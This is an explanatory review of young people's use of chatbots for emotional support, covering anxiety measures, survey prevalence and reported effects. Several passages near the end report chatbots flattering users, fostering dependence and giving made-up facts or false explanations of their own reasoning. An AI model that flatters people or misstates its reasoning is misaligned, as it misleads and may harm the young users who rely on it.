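# Using chatbots for emotional support and reassurance: benefits, harms and evidence from young people

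## What counts as support from a chatbot, and how is its effect measured?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Many young people (aged about 10 to 24) now type their worries into one, such as a quarrel with a friend, a low mood or an illness they fear they have. Emotional support means listening to someone in distress, comforting them or giving them advice. Researchers have studied chatbot support through surveys, interviews and trials. Their results are hard to compare because the studies differ in what the chatbot provided and in how long afterwards researchers followed up with users.

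An invented case shows the difficulty. A 15-year-old girl has an MRI scan of her knee after a football injury. The report appears in her patient app at eleven at night, while her parents are asleep, and mentions an "incidental lesion in the distal femur". She pastes the phrase into a chatbot and asks whether she has cancer.

The chatbot may give her an explanation of the terms. A lesion is any patch of tissue that looks different from its surroundings, "incidental" means the radiologist found it while looking for something else, and the distal femur is the knee end of the thigh bone. It may offer comfort by telling her that most people would be frightened, reading that alone at night. Or it may offer reassurance, a statement that what she fears is unlikely or harmless, such as "it's nothing, you'll be fine." A real reply would probably mix all three, but each has its own evidence.

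Most of that evidence comes from doctors' consultations with adults. Belton, Birkinshaw and Pincus (2022), in *Patient-centered consultations for persons with musculoskeletal conditions*, reviewed it for people with lasting muscle and joint pain. When clinicians acknowledged the pain as real and the distress as normal, patients were more satisfied, disclosed more and reported better mood. Explanations of the likely course and the options were associated with less anxiety and a greater sense of control. (The review's term for this is "cognitive reassurance", which is closer to what the girl would call an explanation.) Blanket optimism, such as "trust me, you will be fine", lowered anxiety at once but was associated with worse outcomes later, especially in people who were already distressed. But in *Testing a Model of Consultation-based Reassurance and Back Pain Outcomes*, which followed patients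 for three months after they saw a family doctor, blanket reassurance was associated with slightly less pain.

What the person is looking for also matters. In *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017) distinguished seeking support, which aims at help in coping with distress, from excessive reassurance-seeking, which aims at "increasing your perceived sense of certainty of safety from harm". They interviewed 20 British adults, ten with obsessive-compulsive disorder and ten with health anxiety (excessive, lasting worry about serious illness). None of the participants with health anxiety reported seeking support. Ten people is a small group, but the finding suggests that some people who bring a health fear to a chatbot may not want comfort.

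The order in which doctors offer comfort and information may also matter. The family doctors interviewed for *‘No need to worry’* thought they had to establish trust and calm before information could change a patient's mind, and some waited until after the physical examination to share their findings. The study reports what doctors believe works and did not measure how patients felt.

### The programs

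The chatbots that most young people use today run on large language models. Developers build such a model by having it repeatedly predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and adjusting its internal numbers after each error. When the girl sends her question, the model calculates a probability for every possible next piece, each a word or part of a word. The software picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text, until the reply is complete. Because the choice is partly random, the same question can get a different answer the next night. Further training, partly on people's ratings of replies, makes the answers more helpful and also more agreeable. The procedure does not separate explaining from comforting or reassuring. Unless she uploads more, the phrase she pasted is the only information about her knee that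 the model receives.

Products built on these models differ in purpose. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (Clark, 2025) distinguishes between general tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini, specialised therapy bots, and digital companions.

- A **general-purpose chatbot** handles any task, from homework to scan reports, and its makers did not design it as a health service.
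- A **purpose-built support chatbot** delivers psychological support or therapy exercises. Wayhaven, an app for American college students, has the user name a problem and a goal, then offers techniques such as breathing exercises and helps to draw up a plan.
- An **AI companion** plays a friend, partner or character in a relationship that continues from one chat to the next.

General-purpose assistants get far more visits than companion chatbots. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, from October 2025, covered 25 consumer chatbots. The ten general assistants had a median of about 152 million visits a month, while the 15 companions had a median of 1.8 million. Nine of the companions and four of the assistants set a minimum age of 18, so the girl is officially too young for most of the companions but old enough for most of the assistants.

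These types overlap in practice. *Generative AI in Youth Mental Health Apps* (Høgsdal, Kyrrestad and Kaiser, 2026) reviewed five apps that researchers had tested on people aged 11 to 24. One, for young Black men in violent neighbourhoods, ran on GPT-4, a model that also powered ChatGPT. Another, inside the Chinese video app Douyin, offered emotional companionship, which makes it both a support tool and a companion. A product's type describes what it is for and how its makers have constrained it, but gives little information about the underlying model.

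People were confiding in computers long before language models. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a program that searched each typed sentence for keywords, which triggered rules for taking the sentence apart and building a reply. In an example from *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a user mentioned trouble with their mother and the program prompted them to say more about her. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a therapist in the style of Carl Rogers by reflecting users' words back to them. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Weizenbaum wanted a platform for research on conversation between people and machines and did not intend to invent the chatbot. He was surprised that users found the program comforting. For *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025), researchers got the original code running again and, with a corrected version of the 1966 script,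 reproduced the published conversation almost exactly. A few pages of rules were enough to comfort people, so a user's feeling of being understood is poor evidence of what a program can do.

The therapy bots of the 2010s worked from scripts. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, an October 2026 paper, names Woebot, Wysa and Tess as the notable ones. Scripts help by keeping the conversation within a structured treatment. But *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* describes scripted programs as rigid and bad at handling anything unexpected, and reports that users often fail to form a working bond with them. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had 100 million users within two months, according to *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*. The Woebot app closed in 2025, and Wysa now puts generated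 text inside a fixed framework. So "chatbot" usually refers to a different kind of program in a 2018 study than in a 2026 study, and results for one kind do not automatically apply to the other.

### Putting a number on anxiety

Researchers measure anxiety mostly by questionnaire, and three come up again and again.

The State-Trait Anxiety Inventory has two halves of 20 items each. The state half asks how people feel "right now", so it suits measuring change over a single evening, while the trait half asks how they feel in general. Each answer scores 1 to 4, so each half runs from 20 to 80. A one-point change on the state half is one step on one item, such as going from "moderately so" to "somewhat" on a statement about feeling tense. *Measures of Anxiety* (Julian, 2011) gives a suggested cutoff of 39 to 40 for clinically significant state anxiety, and 54 to 55 for older adults. It does not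 give the smallest change that a person would notice. There is also a version for children.

On the GAD-7, people rate how often they have had each of seven problems over the past two weeks, such as trouble relaxing or being unable to stop worrying. Each rating runs from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so totals range from 0 to 21. A one-point rise could mean that someone had trouble relaxing on more than half the days instead of several. Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues (2006), in *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, tested it on adults in 15 American clinics and proposed scores of 5, 10 and 15 as the starting points of mild, moderate and severe anxiety. Patients diagnosed with generalised anxiety disorder by an interviewer averaged 14.4, and the others averaged 4.9.

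A high GAD-7 score falls well short of a diagnosis. In that study, 89% of people with the disorder scored 10 or more, but only 29% of those who scored that high had it. *Assessing anxiety among adolescents in Hong Kong* found that a cut-off of 7 worked best for people aged 15 to 24, and that only about 6% of positive results were correct. Most of the young people a survey reports as "above the threshold" on the GAD-7 may therefore not have the disorder.

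In *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference*, Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues (2021) pooled two British depression trials with 1,122 adults to find how far an anxiety score had to fall before a patient was as likely as not to report feeling better. The average was 3.3 points, but it depended heavily on the starting score, ranging from no change in people with very mild anxiety to 10 points in those with the most severe. We can't assume the same figures apply to adolescents.

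The Revised Children's Anxiety and Depression Scale (RCADS), for children and teenagers aged 8 to 18, has 47 items, each scored from 0 ("never") to 3 ("always"). Typical scores vary with age and sex, so users convert raw totals to T-scores, on which 50 is the average for the young person's group and 10 points are one standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread). CORC's *Revised Children's Anxiety and Depression Scale*, a guide for services that use the questionnaire, puts a T-score of 65 at roughly the top 7% of young people of the same age and 70 at roughly the top 2%. The scale's developers call these the borderline and clinical thresholds. *Revised Children’s Anxiety and Depression Scale User’s Guide*, by Chorpita, Ebesutani and Spence (2022), includes the conversion tables. For a girl in the ninth or tenth grade of an American school, about the age of the girl with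 the scan, 12 raw points on the six generalised anxiety items give a T-score of 64, 13 give 67 and 14 give 70. Answering two of those items one step higher would therefore move her from below the borderline threshold to the clinical one. A boy in the same grades reaches 67 with 12 points.

### Comparing people

Because the scales have different lengths, researchers often convert results to an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. In an invented example, young people who used a support chatbot for a month average 8 on the GAD-7 and a comparison group averages 10, with a standard deviation of 5. The effect size is (10 − 8) / 5 = 0.4. A difference of 4 points on the state anxiety scale, with a standard deviation of 10, is also 0.4. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.4 means that about 66% of the chatbot group are less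 anxious than the average member of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. By convention, 0.5 counts as moderate and 0.8 as large. The effect size also depends on how much scores vary within the sample, so the same two-point difference with a standard deviation of 4 would give 0.5.

Whether a study can show that the chatbot caused the gap depends on the study's design. In a cross-sectional survey, people answer questions only once. If chatbot users turn out to be more anxious than others, the chatbot may have made them anxious, they may have turned to it because they were anxious, or something else, such as loneliness, may have caused both the anxiety and the chatbot use.

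Surveys often report such links as odds ratios. Say that 200 of 1,000 teenagers in an invented survey ask chatbots for support, and that 60 of those 200 are anxious. Their odds of anxiety are 60 to 140, or 0.43. Among the other 800, 160 are anxious, which makes odds of 160 to 640, or 0.25. Dividing one by the other gives an odds ratio of 1.7. (It does not mean "1.7 times as likely": the plain rates are 30% and 20%, a ratio of 1.5.)

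An adjusted odds ratio compares chatbot users with non-users who are similar in other ways, such as how lonely they are. Suppose 120 of the 200 chatbot users are lonely but only 160 of the other 800 teenagers are, and that in both groups 40% of the lonely and 15% of the rest are anxious. Those rates produce the totals above. But chatbot users are no more likely to be anxious than non-users who are equally lonely, so the odds ratio adjusted for loneliness is 1. In practice, researchers use a statistical model to adjust for many factors at once. The model can adjust only for what the survey asked about, and if chatbot use itself makes people lonelier, adjusting for loneliness leaves part of the harm out of the estimate.

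Following people over time shows what came first. For example, Kounali, Button and colleagues (2022), in *How much change is enough?*, questioned 400 British patients four times at two-week intervals, so they could compare each change in score with the change the patient reported. But people still choose the support they receive, or others choose it for them. In the back pain study, blanket reassurance may be linked to less pain because doctors say "you'll be fine" to patients who are going to be fine. The researchers considered this explanation and thought it limited.

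A randomised trial assigns people to groups by chance, so they don't sort themselves into chatbot users and non-users. How to interpret its result depends on what the comparison group received. Of the five app studies that Høgsdal and colleagues reviewed, two were randomised. One compared the Douyin companion with a waiting list, which offers no particular alternative to the chatbot. The other compared a to-do app that included a chatbot with the same app without one, which is a better test of what the chatbot itself adds. The remaining three had no comparison group, which makes any improvement hard to attribute to the chatbot, because people tend to sign up for help when they feel at their worst and many would have improved anyway.

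### After the chat and a month later

Suppose the girl's state anxiety score is 60 when she opens the chatbot and 42 when she closes it. She feels better, which matters at midnight. But fear also tends to fade by itself, so the chatbot may not have caused the whole drop, and one evening will barely change her score on a questionnaire about the past two weeks. What happens next may depend on the reply she got. If it explained what "lesion" means, she will still know when she sees the word again. If it told her only that she would be fine, then according to a review by Belton and colleagues, she has no new way of coping when the worry comes back, and she may return to ask again, which can keep anxiety going. They also cite some evidence that patients who found a consultation more reassuring sought less help afterwards, and they call for larger studies.

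Even over weeks, patients' own sense of whether they have improved can differ from the change in their symptom scores. In the trials that Bauer-Staeb and colleagues pooled, the two disagreed about 29% of the time, with improvement on the GAD-7 anxiety scale judged by cut-offs fitted to those same patients. A study that asks users whether a chat helped and a study that measures their anxiety a month later can therefore reach opposite conclusions and both be right. Long follow-ups are rare. Among the five youth apps, the longest was three months, and the study of Wayhaven stopped after one week.

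## How many young people ask chatbots for emotional support?

By November 2025, about one in five Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice about their mental health. In other surveys from 2025 and 2026, the share of young people who do something similar ranged from under 3% to nearly 60%. Much of this variation arises because researchers asked different questions of different groups, but one large gap between two British surveys is hard to explain.

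### The two RAND surveys

The American figure comes from RAND, a non-profit research organisation that has asked young people almost the same question twice. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey from February and March 2025. The researchers contacted 2,125 people aged 12 to 21 through two standing survey panels that recruit households at random, and 1,058 (49.8%) responded. They were asked whether they had turned to generative AI for "advice or help" when they felt sad, angry or nervous, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Snapchat's My AI given as examples. After weighting, which counts under-represented groups more heavily to match the population, 13.1% said yes, equivalent to about 5.4 million people.

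*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of people of the same ages. Of the 1,727 people invited, 1,009 (58.4%) answered, and 19.2% said yes, which represents about 8.2 million people. The researchers had changed the wording slightly since March. They now asked about "AI chatbots", added Character.AI and Meta AI to the examples, and asked about mental health advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. A student who had asked ChatGPT how to cope with exam stress could therefore have answered no in March and yes in November.

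RAND announced in *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) that use had risen by more than 40% in a year, although the surveys were only about eight months apart. Each survey had roughly 1,000 respondents, so chance could move either percentage by about two points either way, and somewhat more after weighting. The six-point rise is therefore probably real, but the added word "stressed" may account for part of it.

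The growth was in occasional use. The share of young people who had asked for advice rose from 13.1% in the earlier survey to 19.2% in November, but the share who asked at least monthly did not rise. It was 8.6% in the earlier survey (65.5% of users) and 8.2%, or about 1 in 12, in November (42.8% of users). The share who had asked but "hardly ever" did so rose from about 4.5% to 11%. About 1 in 90 young people asked daily or almost daily in November (5.8% of users).

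Most of the new users also seem to have been under 18. Among 18- to 21-year-olds, the share rose only slightly, from 22.2% to 24.1%, and the first figure is based on only 147 people. Subtracting that age group from the totals gives a share of about 8% for 12- to 17-year-olds in early 2025 and about 16% in November.

Nearly two-thirds of the November users (63.3%, or about 5 million people) had told no one that they asked a chatbot for this kind of advice. Of all the November users, 28.0% had told a friend and 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. Users who had talked to a doctor about their mental health in the previous six months were no more likely than others to have told someone, but there were only 54 of them, so the survey could have missed a sizeable difference. McBain and colleagues know of no comparable figure for how many young people hide human counselling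 from their parents, so we can't tell whether 63% is unusually high. More than half of the users hardly ever ask for this advice, so some may not have thought it worth mentioning.

### Higher and lower figures

Estimates of how many young people ask chatbots for emotional support range from 2.7% to 39% in British surveys alone. *AI and Teenagers*, by the Youth Endowment Fund, a charity that works to prevent youth violence, surveyed nearly 11,000 people aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales. In the past year, 53% had used online mental health support of any kind, and 25% had used an AI chatbot for it. *Generation Isolation 2025*, by OnSide, a charity that runs youth centres, found that 39% had turned to AI for advice, support or company. The pollster YouGov surveyed 5,035 people aged 11 to 18 in England for that report in August and September 2025. But *General-purpose AI as a source of mental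 health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) found that only 662 of 24,132 students in English schools and colleges, or 2.7%, had used AI for mental health support in the past year. The students answered between February and May 2025.

In the United States, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 12% of 13- to 17-year-olds had used chatbots for emotional support or advice by the autumn of 2025. Surgo Health and the Jed Foundation found the same percentage for use of generative AI for mental health among people aged 13 to 24. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), by Common Sense Media, reports much higher figures. Common Sense Media, an advocacy group concerned with children and technology, had a polling firm question 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of these children, 86% used AI in some form. Among those users, 37% had discussed their feelings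 or personal problems with it, and 57% had asked about their health or body.

| Survey | Ages | What counted | Period | Share of everyone asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okechukwu and colleagues | 11–18 | Mental health support | Past year | 2.7% |
| Pew Research Center | 13–17 | Emotional support or advice | Ever | 12% |
| McBain and colleagues, early 2025 | 12–21 | Advice or help when sad, angry or nervous | Ever | 13.1% |
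| McBain and colleagues, November 2025 | 12–21 | Mental health advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | Ever | 19.2% |
| Youth Endowment Fund | 13–17 | Mental health support | Past year | 25% |
| Common Sense Media | 9–17 | Discussing feelings or personal problems | Ever | About 32% |
| OnSide | 11–18 | Advice, support or company of any kind | Not specified | 39% |

### Why the figures differ

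In OnSide's survey, "support" included practical help as well as emotional support. When OnSide asked the 39% what they had used AI for, the most common answer was schoolwork or revision (59% of them), followed by everyday information such as train times (38%). Only 15% had wanted help with feelings such as sadness, stress or loneliness, and 11% advice about mental health. These are about 6% and 4% of all the young people surveyed. Adding friendship advice and company would raise the total to 20% at most, and probably less, because some people will have ticked several answers.

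The Jed Foundation, an American charity for young people's mental health, asked an even broader question. *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that nearly three in five students had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely. That would include students who generated pictures to distract themselves after a bad day. The students, about 5,500 in total, also came from schools and districts enrolled in the foundation's programmes, and these schools may differ from others.

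Okechukwu and colleagues think their figure is low partly because of how they framed the question. In most surveys, researchers ask what people do with AI and list support among other uses. Okechukwu and colleagues asked students where they had gone for mental health support, and listed AI alongside options ranging from informational websites to specialist services. The same person might answer these questions differently. For example, Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old Texan in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), was so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT, "Will I be OK? Will my GPA still be fine?" He would presumably say yes if asked whether he had sought help from AI when nervous, but might not think of ChatGPT if asked to list his sources of mental health support.

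That explanation doesn't account for the gap with the Youth Endowment Fund's figure. The fund also counted chatbots as one form of mental health support and asked about the past year, but it found nine times as many users. The samples differ in age, since more than half of the students in the school survey were in school years for ages 11 to 14, while the fund questioned nobody under 13. The schools also chose to take part and were mainly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool. Neither difference looks big enough to produce a ninefold gap, so at least one of the two figures may be a poor guide to English teenagers in general.

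The period a question covers has a more predictable effect, since more people have ever done something than have done it in the past year. By that logic, RAND's figures should be higher than the Youth Endowment Fund's. They are lower, so some other difference between the two surveys must have a larger effect. Surveys also differ on frequency of use. Of the AI users in the Common Sense Media survey, 23% discussed feelings or personal problems at least monthly, which is about 20% of all the children surveyed and more than twice RAND's 8%. Common Sense Media's survey was later, which may explain some of the gap. Its question was also broader, since a child can complain to a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend without wanting mental health advice, and its definition of AI included search summaries and writing assistants as well as chatbots.

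Two surveys with identical results could also appear to disagree just because some headlines give shares of AI users and others give shares of all young people. Pew Research Center's 12% is a share of all the teenagers it surveyed. *Scientific American*'s *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns* reports that 64% of them had used a chatbot, so the same answers make 19% of chatbot users.

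Who is in the sample can matter even more. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that 40% of the first-year applied psychology students in its sample had some experience of using chatbots in this way. The paper contrasts this with an early 2024 survey of 428 American students, which found 5%. Psychology students may well be more interested in such tools than other students, and chatbots spread quickly after early 2024, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from each.

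### What a pooled estimate can tell

In *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026) tried to combine surveys from January 2024 to April 2026, covering all ages. They say published estimates range from 3% to 70% of AI users, but neither figure is really an estimate of how many AI users seek support.

The 3% comes from Anthropic, which analysed 4.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude and classed 2.9% of them as "affective", a category that included seeking emotional support. This is a share of conversations, so the share of users could be much higher. If every user had 100 chats a month and three were about a break-up, 3% of conversations would be affective even though every user had sought support. The 70% comes from a 2025 Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 teenagers, 72% of whom had used AI companions. Only 12%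 of those surveyed had used them for emotional or mental health support.

The reviewers' own estimate is that 27% of AI users have used it for mental health support, and 21% of young people. The figure for young people is what one gets by averaging four surveys:

- 12% in the 2025 Common Sense Media survey.
- 13.1% in the first RAND survey.
- 23% in a British survey of children aged 9 to 17 by Internet Matters, an online safety organisation. These children had sought advice of some kind, and only 3% reported using AI for emotional help or therapy.
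- 36% in a survey by the security company Norton, which asked parents whether their child used AI for emotional support or companionship.

The 21% average combines answers to such different questions that it doesn't measure any one thing, and it is less trustworthy than either RAND figure. Bodner and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say an exact estimate is impossible until researchers agree on definitions.

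They also compared polls by whether the pollsters had verified that respondents were real people. The five verified polls averaged 19%, and the other fourteen averaged 35.8%. Automated or careless answers could inflate the unverified polls. The true gap may be wider, because four of the verified polls found between 5% and 16%, and a small survey of 107 members of the public raised their average by finding 47%. Most of these polls covered adults, so the comparison is only a reason for caution about online polls of young people.

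The same set of conversations can produce very different estimates depending on the definition used. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. Under a strict definition, which required a real person to be explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, 0.21% qualified. Under a loose definition, which included any conversation that at least touched on mental health, 4.90% qualified, about 23 times as many. When the researchers checked 370 conversations by hand, they found that about a third of those the model had labelled as related to mental health were not.

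### Who uses chatbots most

Among young Americans, use rises with age. In the second RAND survey, the odds of having asked for mental health advice were 3.65 times as high at 18 to 21 as at 12 to 14, after researchers adjusted for the other characteristics they recorded. In the Common Sense Media survey, 29% of AI users aged 9 to 12 had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 48% of those aged 16 and 17. Among adults, however, use is more common among younger people than older ones, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

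Girls and young women use chatbots for mental health advice more than boys and young men do, at least in the United States. In November, RAND found that 25.0% of females did so, compared with about 14% of everyone else, based on the overall figure. OnSide found that more boys (41%) than girls (36%) turn to AI, but its figures include use for homework and train times, so they give little information about who seeks comfort.

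Young people who are struggling use chatbots for support more than others do. In the Common Sense Media survey, 45% of AI users who felt lonely at least some of the time had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, against 31% of those who rarely or never felt lonely. The Youth Endowment Fund found that 38% of teenagers who had been victims of serious violence had used a chatbot for mental health support, as had 44% of those who had committed it, compared with 23% of their peers. In RAND's survey, 27.7% of those who had recently spoken to a doctor about their mental health had used chatbots for support. Okechukwu and colleagues also found more use among students with higher anxiety and depression scores. All these surveys are cross-sectional, so they don't establish cause and effect.

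Most children would rather confide in a person. In the Common Sense Media survey, 5% of children said they would take their feelings or personal problems to a chatbot first. The figure was 16% among children who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10, and 2% among those who rated it at 9 or 10. But the 16% represents about 40 children at most, because more than 80% of the children rated their happiness at 7 or higher.

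The differences by race in the RAND data are based on even fewer people. Compared with White youth, young people outside the Black, Hispanic and White categories had 2.5 times the odds of having asked a chatbot for mental health advice, but only 17 people in that group had done so. The much larger English school survey gives this some support, since Asian students there also reported more use than White students.

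In the RAND study, among those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, Black youth had 5.45 times the odds of White youth of doing so at least monthly. The sample included only 16 Black users, so one different answer would have changed their monthly rate by about six percentage points before weighting. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, runs from 1.4 to 20.7. McBain and colleagues also made more than 40 such comparisons, and about two would be expected to pass the usual test of statistical significance even if no real differences existed. They suggest that Black youth may find professionals less responsive to their needs or harder to reach, but a larger sample is needed to confirm that the difference exists.

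## What effects do young people report, on mood and on health worries?

Most young people who have asked a chatbot about their mental health say it helped, but the share varies between surveys. In RAND's November 2025 survey of Americans aged 12 to 21, 91.7% of those who had asked for mental health advice called it helpful. In OxWell, the 2025 survey of English students that Okechukwu and colleagues analysed, 55.9% of users called it helpful.

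Much of the gap probably comes from the answer choices. RAND's survey had no neutral option, and 25.0% of users called the advice very helpful and 66.7% somewhat helpful. OxWell's question, "How helpful was the support?", had three possible answers. Of the 580 students who answered, 324 chose "helpful", 182 (31.4%) chose "neither helpful nor unhelpful" and 74 (12.8%) chose "unhelpful". A student who thought the chat was just all right would probably have picked "somewhat helpful" in RAND's survey and the neutral answer in OxWell.

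If OxWell had offered no neutral answer and the 182 neutral students had divided in the same way as the others, 81.4% would have called the support helpful. If all 182 had chosen "helpful", the share would have been 87.2%. On these assumptions, the neutral answer would explain roughly 70% to 90% of the gap. The remaining few points could be chance, since RAND's figure comes from only about 200 users.

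OxWell's students were also younger on the whole, and they rated "support", while RAND's respondents rated "advice". Someone who got one usable tip for exam nerves might call it helpful advice but hesitate to call it helpful support. Still, rates of dissatisfaction were fairly similar. About one user in eight called the support unhelpful in OxWell, and about one in twelve did not call the advice helpful in RAND's survey.

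A rating of this kind reflects how someone remembers feeling about a chat, sometimes months later. It can't show whether the person's anxiety fell, whether it would have fallen anyway by the next morning, or whether the advice was good. For example, a boy who is told he was right to shout at his friend may rate that answer as helpful even if he loses the friend as a result.

The ratings also varied little between groups. Okechukwu and colleagues found that students with high anxiety and depression scores were no more or less likely than others to call the support helpful. The only clear exception was Asian and Asian British students, whose odds of calling it helpful were about twice as high. The analysis included 541 students, so it could have missed modest differences.

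In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, users of chatbots (mainly ChatGPT) mostly found them helpful and seldom reported bad experiences, yet most of the psychology students surveyed would not recommend them for mental health. The paper attributes this to the students valuing professional help more. Participants in a second sample, drawn from the general public, were more willing to recommend chatbots.

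The timing of the question may also matter. Surgo Health, a research company, and the Jed Foundation surveyed more than 1,300 Americans aged 13 to 24. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* reports that short-term relief after using AI was common but did not consistently lead to positive experiences over time. Only 12% of the sample had used AI for their mental health, so this finding comes from about 160 people. If it holds more widely, users will give better ratings when surveyed the same evening they use AI than when surveyed months later.

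### What users like and dislike

Most people in both samples of *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* ranked constant availability and accessibility first among their reasons for using a chatbot. According to the paper, people's reasons mirror the usual obstacles to getting care, such as cost, stigma and a shortage of services.

The Jed Foundation's *AI can be a bridge to care* reports that 65% of the users in the Surgo survey turned to AI because they had nobody they trusted to confide in. Young people were two to three times as likely to have used AI for their mental health if their caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help, or if they didn't know they could get professional help. The foundation concludes that young people turn to AI because other options feel out of reach, and not because it works well. The answers support the first claim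 but not the second, because people's reasons for trying AI are little evidence of how well it worked.

Young people also like that chatbots don't judge them. Patel, in *AI Chatbots*, describes a 2026 discussion among 16- to 21-year-olds in the AI Youth Council, a group at a British research centre for children's health technology. One member thought that young people find it easier to tell a chatbot intimate things because it accepts whatever they say, and that this can make them feel seen. Others pointed out that young people have no history with a chatbot, whereas they may have had a bad experience with a doctor or worry that gossip has already shaped what people at school think of them.

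The appeal of privacy is more complicated. The psychology students valued the anonymity of chatbots, but a member of Patel's group would not feel comfortable if a company stored their medical information, and others wondered whether the company could store it without identifying details. These concerns differ in who might find out, since a chat can be secret from a teenager's parents and still be stored on a company's servers.

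Some young people use chatbots to make sense of their feelings. University of Bath's *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (2026) reports a survey of 2,020 of the university's students, a quarter of whom had used generative AI for mental health support in the previous six months. They used it for advice when distressed, as a personal therapist or coach, and to understand their mental health. That last use could include asking for help to name a feeling. For instance, a first-year student who has slept badly and avoided her flatmates for two weeks might ask whether this sounds like homesickness, exhaustion or depression. The university's account does not include how students felt after using AI. The survey covered only one university, and 9.1% of the students invited took part. Those with strong feelings about AI or their own mental health may have been more likely to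 respond.

Interviews give a more positive picture than surveys do. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites interviews by Siddals and colleagues with users of generative AI chatbots, who described better relationships and healing from trauma and loss. These accounts suggest that some people get more than a distraction from chatbots, but they don't show how common such experiences are, and the interviews did not focus on young people.

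The complaints are mostly about answers that don't fit the person or that flatter them. "I don't think a chatbot can ever fully understand someone's context or situation," said one member of Patel's group. Patel gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot they feel very sad. They may have lost a pet, be having trouble at school or be seriously unwell, and they would need different help in each case. Unless the user explains or the chatbot asks, the reply has to be general enough to cover all three.

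MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health*, a report on the Surgo survey, put the complaint about flattery in its headline: "It Just Tells Me What I Want to Hear". Patel's group theorized that chatbots tend to give welcome answers because companies profit when users stay. But the group also listed unconditional validation among the reasons people like chatbots. A reply that feels like acceptance to one user can feel like empty agreement to another, or to the same user a week later.

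*I am here for you* (2025), a study of how adolescents respond to chatbots that talk like a friend, notes that people who have supportive conversations with chatbots often report signs of strong attachment or dependence as well as feeling supported. It also cites an experiment in which a week with a friend-like chatbot produced a stronger sense of a social bond than a week with a plainer one. OxWell's scale allows only one answer, so a user who feels comforted every night but can't sleep without the chat might reasonably choose "helpful".

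Young people want more from such a tool than the ratings might suggest. Poulsen, Hickie and colleagues (2026), in *Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence*, held online workshops with 32 young people in Australia about redesigning Mia, a chatbot made for professionals in youth services. The participants' themes included knowing what is "under the hood", personalising the tool safely, and making AI more human without making care less human. Because they were discussing a product they might use one day, their views provide little evidence about its effects. Groot, Ainsworth and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding University Students' Experiences of Engaging With AI and Apps*, describe weak engagement and high dropout as obstacles for automated wellbeing tools aimed at students.

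### Worries about the body

There is far less evidence on worries about physical health. The Common Sense Media figure of 57% is only the share of young AI users who had asked about their health or body, whether about a rash or building muscle. The RAND and OxWell ratings cover only mental health. We therefore can't tell from these surveys whether a teenager who asked about a lump, a missed period, the side effects of a new medicine or a word in a scan report came away calmer, more worried or more willing to see a doctor.

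The discussion that Patel describes is the closest thing to direct testimony, and it is mainly about trust. Asked whether they would trust a chatbot to give health advice, most of the group said no. They gave several reasons:

- A chatbot may have learned from pseudo-medicine as well as medicine.
- It can make up facts and present them as true.
- Users often can't see how it reached an answer, and if they ask, the explanation may be false as well.
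- People skim the reply and miss the warning not to rely on it for health advice.

The group also understood why someone would ask a chatbot anyway. It answers faster than a family doctor can see a patient, and some people can't easily see a doctor. Others have a question that seems too small for an appointment, or a problem that embarrasses them. Embarrassment presumably matters a good deal for sexual health, although Patel does not report the group discussing it separately.

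One member said that when she searched Google for information during an outbreak of meningitis B in Kent in March 2026, the AI summary at the top of the results put material from the forum Reddit ahead of anything from the National Health Service. Meningitis B can kill within a day, so the order of sources could matter a great deal to a frightened student with a headache. Patel doesn't say whether the summary alarmed or calmed her.

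All this is weak evidence about effects. The group's task was to explore the possible risks of chatbots, with facilitators and a card of prepared questions, so risks were bound to come up. Its members had joined a council on AI and probably know more about the subject than most people their age. Much of what they said was about why "someone" might use a chatbot, not about their own experiences. The organisers also left out under-16s because recent news stories had linked chatbots to self-harm.

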